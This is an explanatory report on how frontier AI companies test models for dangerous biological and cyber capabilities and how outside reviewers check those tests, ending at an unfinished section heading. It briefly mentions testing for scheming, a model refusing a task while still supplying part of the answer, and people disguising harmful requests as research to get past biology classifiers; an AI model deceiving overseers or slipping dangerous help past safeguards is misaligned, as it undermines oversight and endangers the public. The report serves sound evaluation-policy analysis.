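# How outside scrutiny changes the testing of frontier AI models

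## How frontier models are tested and who checks the tests

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Before a company releases one, it usually tests the model for abilities that could cause great harm if misused, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers. It also tests for economically important abilities, such as writing software. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The company then publishes a model report, which many companies call a "system card" or "model card", and cites the results as part of its case for release.

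AI companies design, run and grade most tests of their frontier models themselves. Outside researchers, specialist testing groups, ranking projects and governments check part of the work, and some see far more of it than others. It is hard to establish whether their checking improves the next round of tests or only makes companies more careful about what they publish.

### From a threat to a release decision

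Testing starts from a company's safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, covers twelve such policies. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Each threshold is based on a threat scenario in which a model could give someone who wants to do harm something they lack. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. This difference is called uplift. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, so the two companies' findings are not exactly comparable even when they are worded the same way.

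Testers rely on substitutes for real-world harm, since they can't let a novice try to make a pathogen with a model's help. These include sets of exam questions, long tasks that the model carries out with software tools, sessions in which experts probe the model, and uplift trials, in which people attempt part of the dangerous work with its help. Testers then try to get the model's best performance through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or extra training, which is called elicitation. They often use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because a refusal hides whether the model knows the answer.

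A model's score means little on its own, so testers compare it with a number fixed in advance or with a human baseline, which is the score people, usually experts, get on the same test. If the model falls clearly short, the company may declare a rule-out, meaning it concludes that the model is below the threshold.

Anthropic followed this route in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. One of its thresholds concerned expert-backed teams creating novel chemical or biological weapons capable of damage far beyond COVID-19. Anthropic ran its automated tests on several snapshots of the model, including a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score from each test. In an uplift trial, it also asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios and assessed whether their plans were feasible. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while experts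 consistently produced largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model did not pass the threshold. The inference is sensible, but it depends on how hard the graduates tried and how well they knew how to use the model.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows what can happen when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold, the top level in its policy. A model at that level can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Four weeks later, OpenAI judged in its *Safety overview*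 (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, and released it with stronger protections. The case for release then rested on the safeguards and no longer on limits to the model's capabilities.

### How a weak step makes a model look safer

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could replace a specialist in telling a beginner why a laboratory procedure failed. It writes 100 troubleshooting questions. Specialists answer 60 correctly on average, and the company sets the threshold at 60 before testing the model. The model scores 48. In its published report, the company states only that it rules out the dangerous ability because the model performed below expert level.

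The company tested the version with safety training, which refused 25 of the questions, and the grader marked every refusal wrong. The model got 48 of the other 75 right, or 64 per cent. At that rate it would have scored 64 on all 100, and the rule-out would have failed. The baseline could have a similar flaw. If each specialist answered only the questions in their own field, 60 overstates what one specialist would score on the whole set, which might be 45. The published sentence is true, but a reader who has only that sentence cannot find either problem.

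Faults like these turn up in real reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for what such reports should contain, cites earlier findings that companies had claimed scores "above human average" without defining who the humans were, and had reported results only from models with the safeguards switched on.

Weak elicitation can make a model score far below its actual ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of one class of flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts. The paper concludes that a test can show a lower bound on a model's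 abilities but never an upper bound, because someone may always find a better way to draw them out.

Taken strictly, that would make every rule-out unsound. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, where testers need only be better than the attackers they have in mind. OpenAI concedes the main point in its own policy, which treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound of what the model can do. A rule-out therefore rests on the assumption that nobody in the threat scenario will get much more out of the model than the testers did, and an outsider can judge that assumption only by knowing what the testers tried.

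A test saturates when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart or rules anything out. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists scores of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview saturated many of its most concrete, objectively scored evaluations. That left the company with noisy trends in past performance and its own staff's impressions, which it called inherently subjective. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still placed the model below the novel-weapons threshold, but described this as a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Such judgments are harder for outsiders to check because they can't regrade staff impressions as they could a set of questions.

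### What the outsiders can see

Most outside checking starts from published documents, and much of it uses nothing else. Academics, independent researchers and journalists read the reports and look for gaps. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and test, and 96.5 per cent of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Rankings also rely largely on documents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies, records how long outside testers had a model before release, how deep their access went and how independent they were.

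Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers can rarely tell from public information the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

Outsiders can also test the model, and anyone can do so once it is on sale. Researchers who rerun published tests can then catch a wrong score, but they are poorly placed to find a hidden danger. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a commercial product's safeguards can mask what the underlying model can do, that usage limits may keep samples too small, and that the model has already been released by then.

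A few outside organisations get access to models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names several that have tested the company's models or supplied tests for them. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete on its own. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, built a test of practical virology. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model deceives the people overseeing it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from several companies before release.

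Outside testers can get early access to a model and still have too little time to test it. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, whereas the European Union's code of practice for such models suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, quotes Anthropic as saying that Apollo expected the experiments it needed to run on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, to take too long and gave no formal assessment.

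In a methodology review, an outside reviewer reads the company's unpublished records instead of running tests. OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the main experiment needed infrastructure that few outsiders have. METR has done a similar review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, which are periodic written arguments about how much danger the company's models collectively pose. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material available to the reviewers, including five passages that Anthropic had removed before publication, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this access can spot faulty reasoning that querying the model would not reveal, but cannot examine anything the company did not record or share.

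Outside evaluators get the closest view from inside the company. In early 2026, four developers gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for a pilot assessment, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Since then, embedded evaluators have worked within companies alongside their staff.

A regulator may hold documents about a model that the public lacks without ever having had access to the model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model, and to send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally.

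The outsiders with the most access are often the least free to discuss what they find. OpenAI's outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. It also offers to pay them, but payment never depends on the results. An academic who relies only on a company's published documents can publish without its approval. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for outside audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

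### Two expectations

Some researchers expect outside scrutiny to work roughly as it does in science. McCaslin and colleagues argue that detailed reporting lets outsiders find errors and lets companies learn from one another's methods. Charnock and colleagues expect that testers with deeper access will miss fewer dangerous abilities and be less likely to overestimate the danger of harmless models. The industry publicly takes a similar view. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body that the large developers support, describes outside assessment as a source of expertise and perspective that complements internal work. A company that expects competent readers has a reason to run tests that will withstand their scrutiny, and it can get credit for good methods that it would not get if they stayed unpublished.

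The competing prediction is that scrutiny leads to minimal reporting, in which a company discloses only what the law requires or what nobody is likely to criticise, and outsiders can no longer check its conclusions. The company's lawyers and press office have reason to prefer this, because critics can attack any number in a report and have much less to attack if it contains none. The law can strengthen this incentive. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a regulator can hold a company to any particular test it names there.

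Some company documents are consistent with this worry. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is a public document that addresses legal requirements separately from the main safety policy, which includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise leaves legal duties that exceed or differ from the policy to other documents. It also states that the company cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Neither document proves that the worry is justified, because companies may separate legal compliance from safety policy for ordinary administrative reasons, and Anthropic's uncertainty about its tests may be sincere.

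A company may have a good reason to omit details from its report, since a full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build the weapon. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company give the sensitive details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report.

A company might improve its tests and share the details with a government institute while publishing less about them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with selected outside organisations. The quality of a test and the quality of the report on it therefore need to be assessed separately.

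### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply whenever outsiders have criticised a test:

1. What did they criticise? A missing number calls for a different remedy from a badly designed test.
2. What could the outsider see: documents, the model, unpublished records or the inside of the company?
3. What changed afterwards, in the test itself or in the report?
4. What shows that scrutiny caused the change?
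5. What stayed hidden?

The fourth is the hardest, because tests change for many reasons. Anthropic said in the Mythos Preview system card that it would put less emphasis on the term "rule-out". It attributed this to a new version of its policy, which still requires the company to address whether a model has crossed the thresholds but asks it to say more than before about the overall level of risk. A suspicious reader could instead see a retreat into vaguer language after years of criticism. But the model had also saturated many of the tests that once made clean rule-outs possible, so the company might have made the change even without outside scrutiny.

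Reports can also become less detailed as models get stronger, because a company that has already applied the safeguards for a threshold has less reason to argue about whether the model crossed it. Anthropic has said that it may then give less detail on that question. Improvements can also come from within the company. The Mythos Preview card mentions oversights, discovered late in the evaluation process, that had put Anthropic at risk of underestimating the model. Critics also tend to focus on the worst reports, and the report after an unusually bad one would probably be better even without the criticism.

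Good evidence that outside criticism changed a company's testing is specific. The company may credit the critic by name, or adopt an unusual recommendation in a form that nobody would have arrived at independently. It may also publish a list of the advice it took and the advice it refused, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The case is stronger if the criticised test changed while similar tests that drew no criticism stayed the same. Timing alone is weak evidence because new models now arrive every few months, so almost any model report comes out shortly after somebody has criticised the last one.

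## Public criticism of biological and chemical test reports

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each reported high scores for new models on biology tests, and on several tests the models matched or beat human experts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still placed their models below their thresholds for dangerous biological ability, and Anthropic did the same for the weaker of the two models it released that May. In June Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the companies had not explained why results like these showed that the models were safe, though he did not argue that the models were dangerous.

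### High scores and missing arguments

OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting for its model o3. The model matched or far exceeded the expert baseline on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but had not yet reached its High threshold. Stein-Perlman could not find any reasoning that connected the scores to this conclusion. OpenAI did not explain how it used the test results to judge how much the models would help novices, or what result would have changed its mind. If a model troubleshoots experiments better than specialists do, it seems natural to guess that it could help a beginner. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think otherwise, but it didn't publish them.

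Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests and mentioned open-ended probing of the model without giving the results. It concluded that the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The report contained no human scores, so outside readers could not tell whether Google DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought that even a model stronger than an expert would be safe. Each claim would need its own evidence.

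Anthropic published many results, many of them with numerical thresholds. It decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, but it mostly didn't explain what crossing a given threshold would mean or which tests it had based these decisions on. Stein-Perlman called the thresholds for Anthropic's uplift trial and for a set of questions about bioweapons absurd. He also noticed that Anthropic had dropped a caveat about its version of LAB-Bench, a set of questions on laboratory biology. With the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had written that it considered this test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. With Claude 4, it reported only that the models were below the threshold.

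Anthropic also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This is a weak argument for Sonnet 4's safety, because if Opus 4 might be over the risk threshold, a somewhat less capable model might be too.

The companies can reasonably reply that exam questions are a poor substitute for laboratory work, since someone with all the right answers may still fail in the lab without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. On this view, a model could beat experts on every published test and still be of little use to a novice. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an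 explosive. A single case in chemistry doesn't settle the question for biology, but a company that relies on this defence has to make it openly and admit that its exam scores prove little in either direction.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, raised a similar concern in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, which examined the biology tests of eight developers. Most of the tests in recent model reports were publicly described benchmarks, which models had saturated quickly, and it was unclear what high scores meant for real risk.

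Stein-Perlman had other complaints, including that the companies did too little to bring out their models' full capabilities in testing. His main request was that they publish their results, explain how they interpreted them and say what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy.

### The STREAM checklist

In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues turned complaints of this kind into STREAM, a standard that companies could follow and outsiders could use to grade test reports. It grew out of an earlier checklist by co-author Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on drafts. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. It covers sets of questions and tasks in chemistry and biology, but not uplift trials or probing by experts.

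| Group | Criteria | What a reader should be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat the test bears on, what scores would rule the ability in or out, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, how the answer key came about, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques for getting the model's best performance |
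| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human comparison group were and how they took the test, or why the company had no such group |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, forecasts, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any disagreements |

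Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. Under the criterion on rule-out scores, for example, a report gets half a point if it states whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. For the full point it must also give the score ranges, justify them, and say whether the company fixed them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample answer to show how little space this takes. In it, an imaginary company registers in advance with an outside body that a score below 60 per cent, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be weak evidence for the ability and would lead to more testing.

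A company gets credit only for what its model report includes. If a test's developers published expert scores in their own paper but the company left those scores out of its report, the company gets no credit for them. The only exception is for sensitive details that an independent body vouches for.

STREAM grades only how a test is reported, not the quality of the test itself. A company could therefore get full marks for a worthless test if its report gave readers enough information to see that the test was worthless.

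### Seven gaps in three reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025, Tom Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. All three came out before STREAM, so the comparison describes the companies' reporting habits but does not show how they respond to a standard.

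For most tests, two of the three researchers independently scored every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one of them did the first scoring of the Gemini report, for lack of time. The researchers sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered objections before finalising the marks. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could mark some items differently.

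They then took, for each criterion, the best mark any test in any report had earned. By this generous measure, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight of them fully. (Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so they don't all apply to one test.) Individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best-documented test reached 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's reached 5 of 19.

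The companies often left out different things, so each could have filled a gap by following a competitor's example. All three ran some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions on practical laboratory virology. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for it but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

Reed and his colleagues added the human scores that Google DeepMind had omitted from its chart. In the original, Gemini 2.5 Pro does somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on all six tests, which looks like steady progress. In the expanded chart, it beats the experts on three tests and is plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is unfair on the virology test, where the experts had answered in a harder format than the model, but the expanded chart still gives a very different overall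 impression from the original.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and his colleagues note in particular that no company printed an example question, gave a full account of its elicitation, or said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

The lack of a sample question matters most when the test is private. Anthropic described one of its tests as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps involved in making them. A reader can't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan. Companies may fear that a sample would reveal something dangerous or leak into the training data of future models. Reed and his colleagues reply that a single question carries little risk of contamination, and that a company can black out the sensitive parts, as OpenAI once did. They are more sympathetic to companies withholding details of elicitation,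 which may help attackers or have commercial value. They would accept an independent body's assurance about whatever a company withholds.

Stein-Perlman had complained that companies did not say what results would lead them to a different conclusion. OpenAI had internal score levels that would signal a crossed threshold, and Anthropic published levels for individual tests, but neither told readers how it would combine the results to reach a conclusion. The researchers accept that a company may prefer to judge the evidence as a whole, but they still want it to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would point to more danger than it expects. The company could revise this set later.

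### How an easy format hid a difference

OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test in a format where the model picks a single correct answer. Its older model o1 and newer model o3 both scored 59 per cent. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which a model must pick out all the correct answers to a question. In SecureBio's tests using this format, o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44 per cent.

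The two formats give different results because picking one answer rewards partial knowledge. A model only has to pick the statement it rates most likely to be correct, and its judgments of the others don't affect its score. In the harder format, a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose every question lists five statements and a model judges each separately. A model that is right about 81 per cent of statements will get 0.81⁵, or about 35 per cent, of the questions completely right, while one that is right about 85 per cent will get 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent. These numbers are invented to fit, but they show how a four-point gain in reliability becomes a nine-point gap when every statement counts. Reed and his colleagues suggest that the easier format may have saturated at 59 per cent, in which case neither model could have scored higher, however much it had improved.

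OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so its 59 per cent and SecureBio's 44 per cent are not directly comparable. The relevant comparison is between o1 and o3 within each format. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI can't have ignored it. OpenAI named the format it had used but failed to warn readers how it might affect the results, although it gave this kind of explanation for ProtocolQA, another test it had modified.

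The flat score does not seem to have misled OpenAI, which was already warning that its models were on the cusp of the threshold. But an outsider who checked that warning against the virology results would have found evidence against it.

### From weak models to guarded models

By the time the comparison appeared in October 2025, the companies had stopped drawing the disputed conclusion about their strongest models. Anthropic was the first to change, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with the protections that its policy then called AI Safety Level 3. It described this as a precaution, because the model's improving test results meant that the company could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with a basic scientific background. In July, OpenAI released an agent that could browse the web and use a computer. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's model report for that release, stated that the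 company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as High anyway. Within a few months, Google DeepMind and xAI had also acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities.

After this change, the case for release depended on safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous content. Someone who steals the model can run it without the classifiers, so the case also depended on the company's computer security. By November 2026, this reasoning determined which customers could buy which product. Anthropic explained in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that the biological and cyber abilities of its strongest models could be misused to create weapons or attacks, and that it had developed the Fable models to offer similar capabilities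 more widely.

The dates make it unlikely that the critics caused the change. Anthropic acted before Stein-Perlman's article and before STREAM existed. OpenAI acted a month after the article, but it had been predicting since April that its models would soon cross the threshold. Both companies said they were being cautious because of uncertainty, and Anthropic linked this to rising scores, which would eventually have made the change necessary even without outside scrutiny.

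The change partly answered the criticism. The companies accepted that scores this high could not support a confident claim of safety, but they never supplied the missing argument about how test scores translate into help for a novice, and they no longer needed one. OpenAI's statement in July would be true whether the model gave a novice almost no help or a great deal.

It would be unfair to call this an evasion, because safeguards create problems for the companies. They block legitimate scientists, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how people who want to do harm can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. The new position also handles risk better than the old one, because wrongly ruling out a danger could help somebody build a weapon, while an unnecessary safeguard annoys customers.

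Reports on safeguards then raised the same problem. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues at length that the company's protections met its own standard, but only a redacted version is public. The internal version includes more on proprietary matters, details that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, or how much stronger they should get as models improve.

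In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that its biology classifiers had not run on any of the traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An outsider who tested the public product would have missed the gap, because the filters were working there. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

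### SecureBio's reviews of OpenAI's models

No developer appears to have announced that it follows STREAM, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 comparison on newer reports. But SecureBio publishes its own reports, which include some of the details that STREAM calls for.

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters switched off. The later version scored 52.0 per cent, plus or minus 0.3, on the Virology Capabilities Test over at least ten runs of 322 questions, and refused none. It outscored every expert who had taken the test, though SecureBio notes that experts often answered only some of the questions. The one expert who beat the model on SecureBio's test of very rare biological knowledge had answered only two questions.

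The review includes the model version, the active safeguards, the size of the test, the number of runs, the uncertainty and the human comparison. This is a real improvement on the 2025 reports, but it is weak evidence that STREAM changed OpenAI's practices, because SecureBio wrote the review and two of its staff had helped write STREAM.

In the April review, the model refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. OpenAI had turned off the external filters, but the model was still trained to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals were also an unreliable sign of safety, because the model sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution.

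For its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also provided a helpful-only variant. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that on one computer-based task with clear potential for misuse, the version intended for release refused outright, while the variant got the highest score SecureBio had ever recorded. The extra access improved the test, and it came within months of a published complaint about refusals. SecureBio routinely asks for such variants, so its persistence may have contributed to OpenAI's decision.

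SecureBio also tested the safeguards after OpenAI released the model to a limited group in June. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99 per cent of the safe biology prompts and refused 66 per cent of the high-risk ones, compared with more than 90 per cent for the best models. SecureBio chose which prompts a model ought to refuse, and OpenAI may draw the line elsewhere, but the figure gives outsiders something specific to dispute, which a company's general assurance does not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* reports that the company again treated the new versions of the model as High in biology and applied the same safeguards as before.

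Even these reviews need careful reading. In April SecureBio scored GPT-5.5 at 53 per cent on its test of rare knowledge. In the summer it scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 68 per cent, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of about 59 per cent for the older model, about six points higher than in April. A different version or set-up of GPT-5.5 probably explains the gap, which is as large as many of the differences that people cite as progress.

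SecureBio lets developers see its reports in advance and mark confidential business information for removal, but they may not remove unfavourable results. It keeps some questions private and gives companies only summary scores, so they can't tune their models to particular tasks. Keeping questions private makes its results more trustworthy, but also gives evaluators a reason to publish few of the example questions that STREAM asks for.

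### The rule-out that remains

Anthropic still uses test results to rule out one biological danger, that a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, but it has become less sure of this conclusion. In June 2026, it placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold for this danger in a "much less clear judgment". It later placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below the threshold too, and said that it held this view "with some uncertainty".

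Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5 was below the threshold because it posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had judged to be below it. This argument is sounder than the similar one about Sonnet 4 that Stein-Perlman criticized, because the stronger model Sonnet 4 was compared with might already have been above the threshold. The conclusion about Opus 5 can still be no more certain than the one about Mythos 5.

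In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also narrowed the definition of its threshold to cover only models that substitute for scarce human expertise. thezvi found this reasonable as the main scenario but worried about dangers that arise in other ways. He expects a company to change a threshold if its model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The public record of what would change a company's mind has therefore hardly improved since 2025, and readers now also have to account for changes in the threshold's wording.

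Disclosure about elicitation shows some improvement. In September 2026 a group of outside reviewers published *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which examines Anthropic's published evidence. For one automated task in biological sequence design, Anthropic had disclosed that human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). The reviewers priced the tokens at about $50, compared this with specialists' wages, and estimated that the humans had received two to ten times the model's resources. They suspect that the model would have scored higher with more resources. They could raise this objection only because Anthropic had published the limits, the kind of detail that Reed and his colleagues had failed to find a year earlier.

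The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold. They were less happy that so much of the case depended on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten in all and only three on chemical weapons. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to examine for other risks. At a minimum, they wanted an outside assessor to see all the unpublished data behind the decision, question the company and publish a conclusion. SecureBio had described this arrangement in a report on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review of the August risk report, had not done so when thezvi wrote about it.

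## Benchmark scores that outsiders measured again

The critics of the biology tests worked from the companies' reports, so they could point out what was missing but could not say what the right score would have been. Someone who can run the same test on the same model can find out. Outsiders can do this mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Since 2024, they have rerun several benchmarks and got scores far above or well below those a company had reported. They have also found wrong answers in the answer keys. In two of the most important cases, though, the organisation that made the benchmark found most of the faults itself.

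### From 5 per cent to 100 per cent

Meta released its suite of cybersecurity tests, *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, in April 2024. In one test, a model attacks small C++ programs that contain a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker corrupt a program's memory by feeding it more data than it has room for. To get full marks, the model must make the program print a score that is impossible in normal use. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1, the 5 per cent that Barnett and Thiergart cite in their example of weak elicitation. Meta's researchers concluded from the suite as a whole that language models "have a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their present state.

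Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, ran the tests again. They thought Meta had made the task unrealistically hard. The model got the program's entire source code and had to reply with a single string. Unlike human security researchers, it couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss.

They first copied Meta's set-up to check that they could reproduce its results. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 in that set-up. They then gave the model a code browser, Python for calculations, a debugger for watching the program run, and a way to submit answers for automatic checking. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The table gives the scores on the buffer overflow tests.

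| Model | Meta's set-up, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 10 attempts | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Extra attempts did little without the tools. All the successes in Meta's set-up were partial, worth half a mark, because the model had only hit on an input of about the right length. Glazunov and Brand therefore expected the score to level off at around 0.50 however often the model tried. The tools did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably because weaker models struggle to chain several tools together. Meta's prompt never mentioned that the model was supposed to exploit a flaw. When the researchers added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much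 as 0.72.

The rerun also uncovered a mistake that had inflated the models' scores. In a second group of tests, on more complicated memory flaws, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 with tools and 20 attempts. But some of the programs crashed as soon as they read a character that wasn't a letter or a digit, which made those tests much easier to pass than Meta had intended. Without this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55.

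Meta's general conclusion still held. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they would matter to the daily work of security researchers, who have to work out where to look in a large system without knowing in advance that there is a flaw. AI Lab Watch later pointed out that the model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, but that Meta's reasoning was still wrong because its tests had not ruled them out. It is unclear whether Meta changed its later testing because of the rerun.

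Google competes with Meta, and the two researchers were also demonstrating their own tool. These possible sources of bias matter less because Meta had published the test code, so anyone who doubted the new scores could run it again.

### Two scores for one Claude model

The gap on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks made by METR, is harder to interpret. The code the model starts with scores 0, and a strong reference solution scores 1. METR got Claude Sonnet 3.6 to score 0.51 on part of the set. Anthropic later tested the same model on the same part and got 0.21, and it got 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's results alone show an improvement of 0.03 between the two models, a tenth of the 0.30 gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6.

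Anthropic said that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, but did not explain why. The two organisations might have used different time limits, supporting software or numbers of attempts. Zach Stein-Perlman, who drew attention to the gap in AI Lab Watch, assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but acknowledged that there might be a good reason for it. He also found that Anthropic had once planned to give its models ten attempts at each task of this kind and count the task as passed if any attempt succeeded. By mid-2025, when he wrote, both Anthropic and OpenAI allowed only one attempt.

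### Why the number of attempts matters

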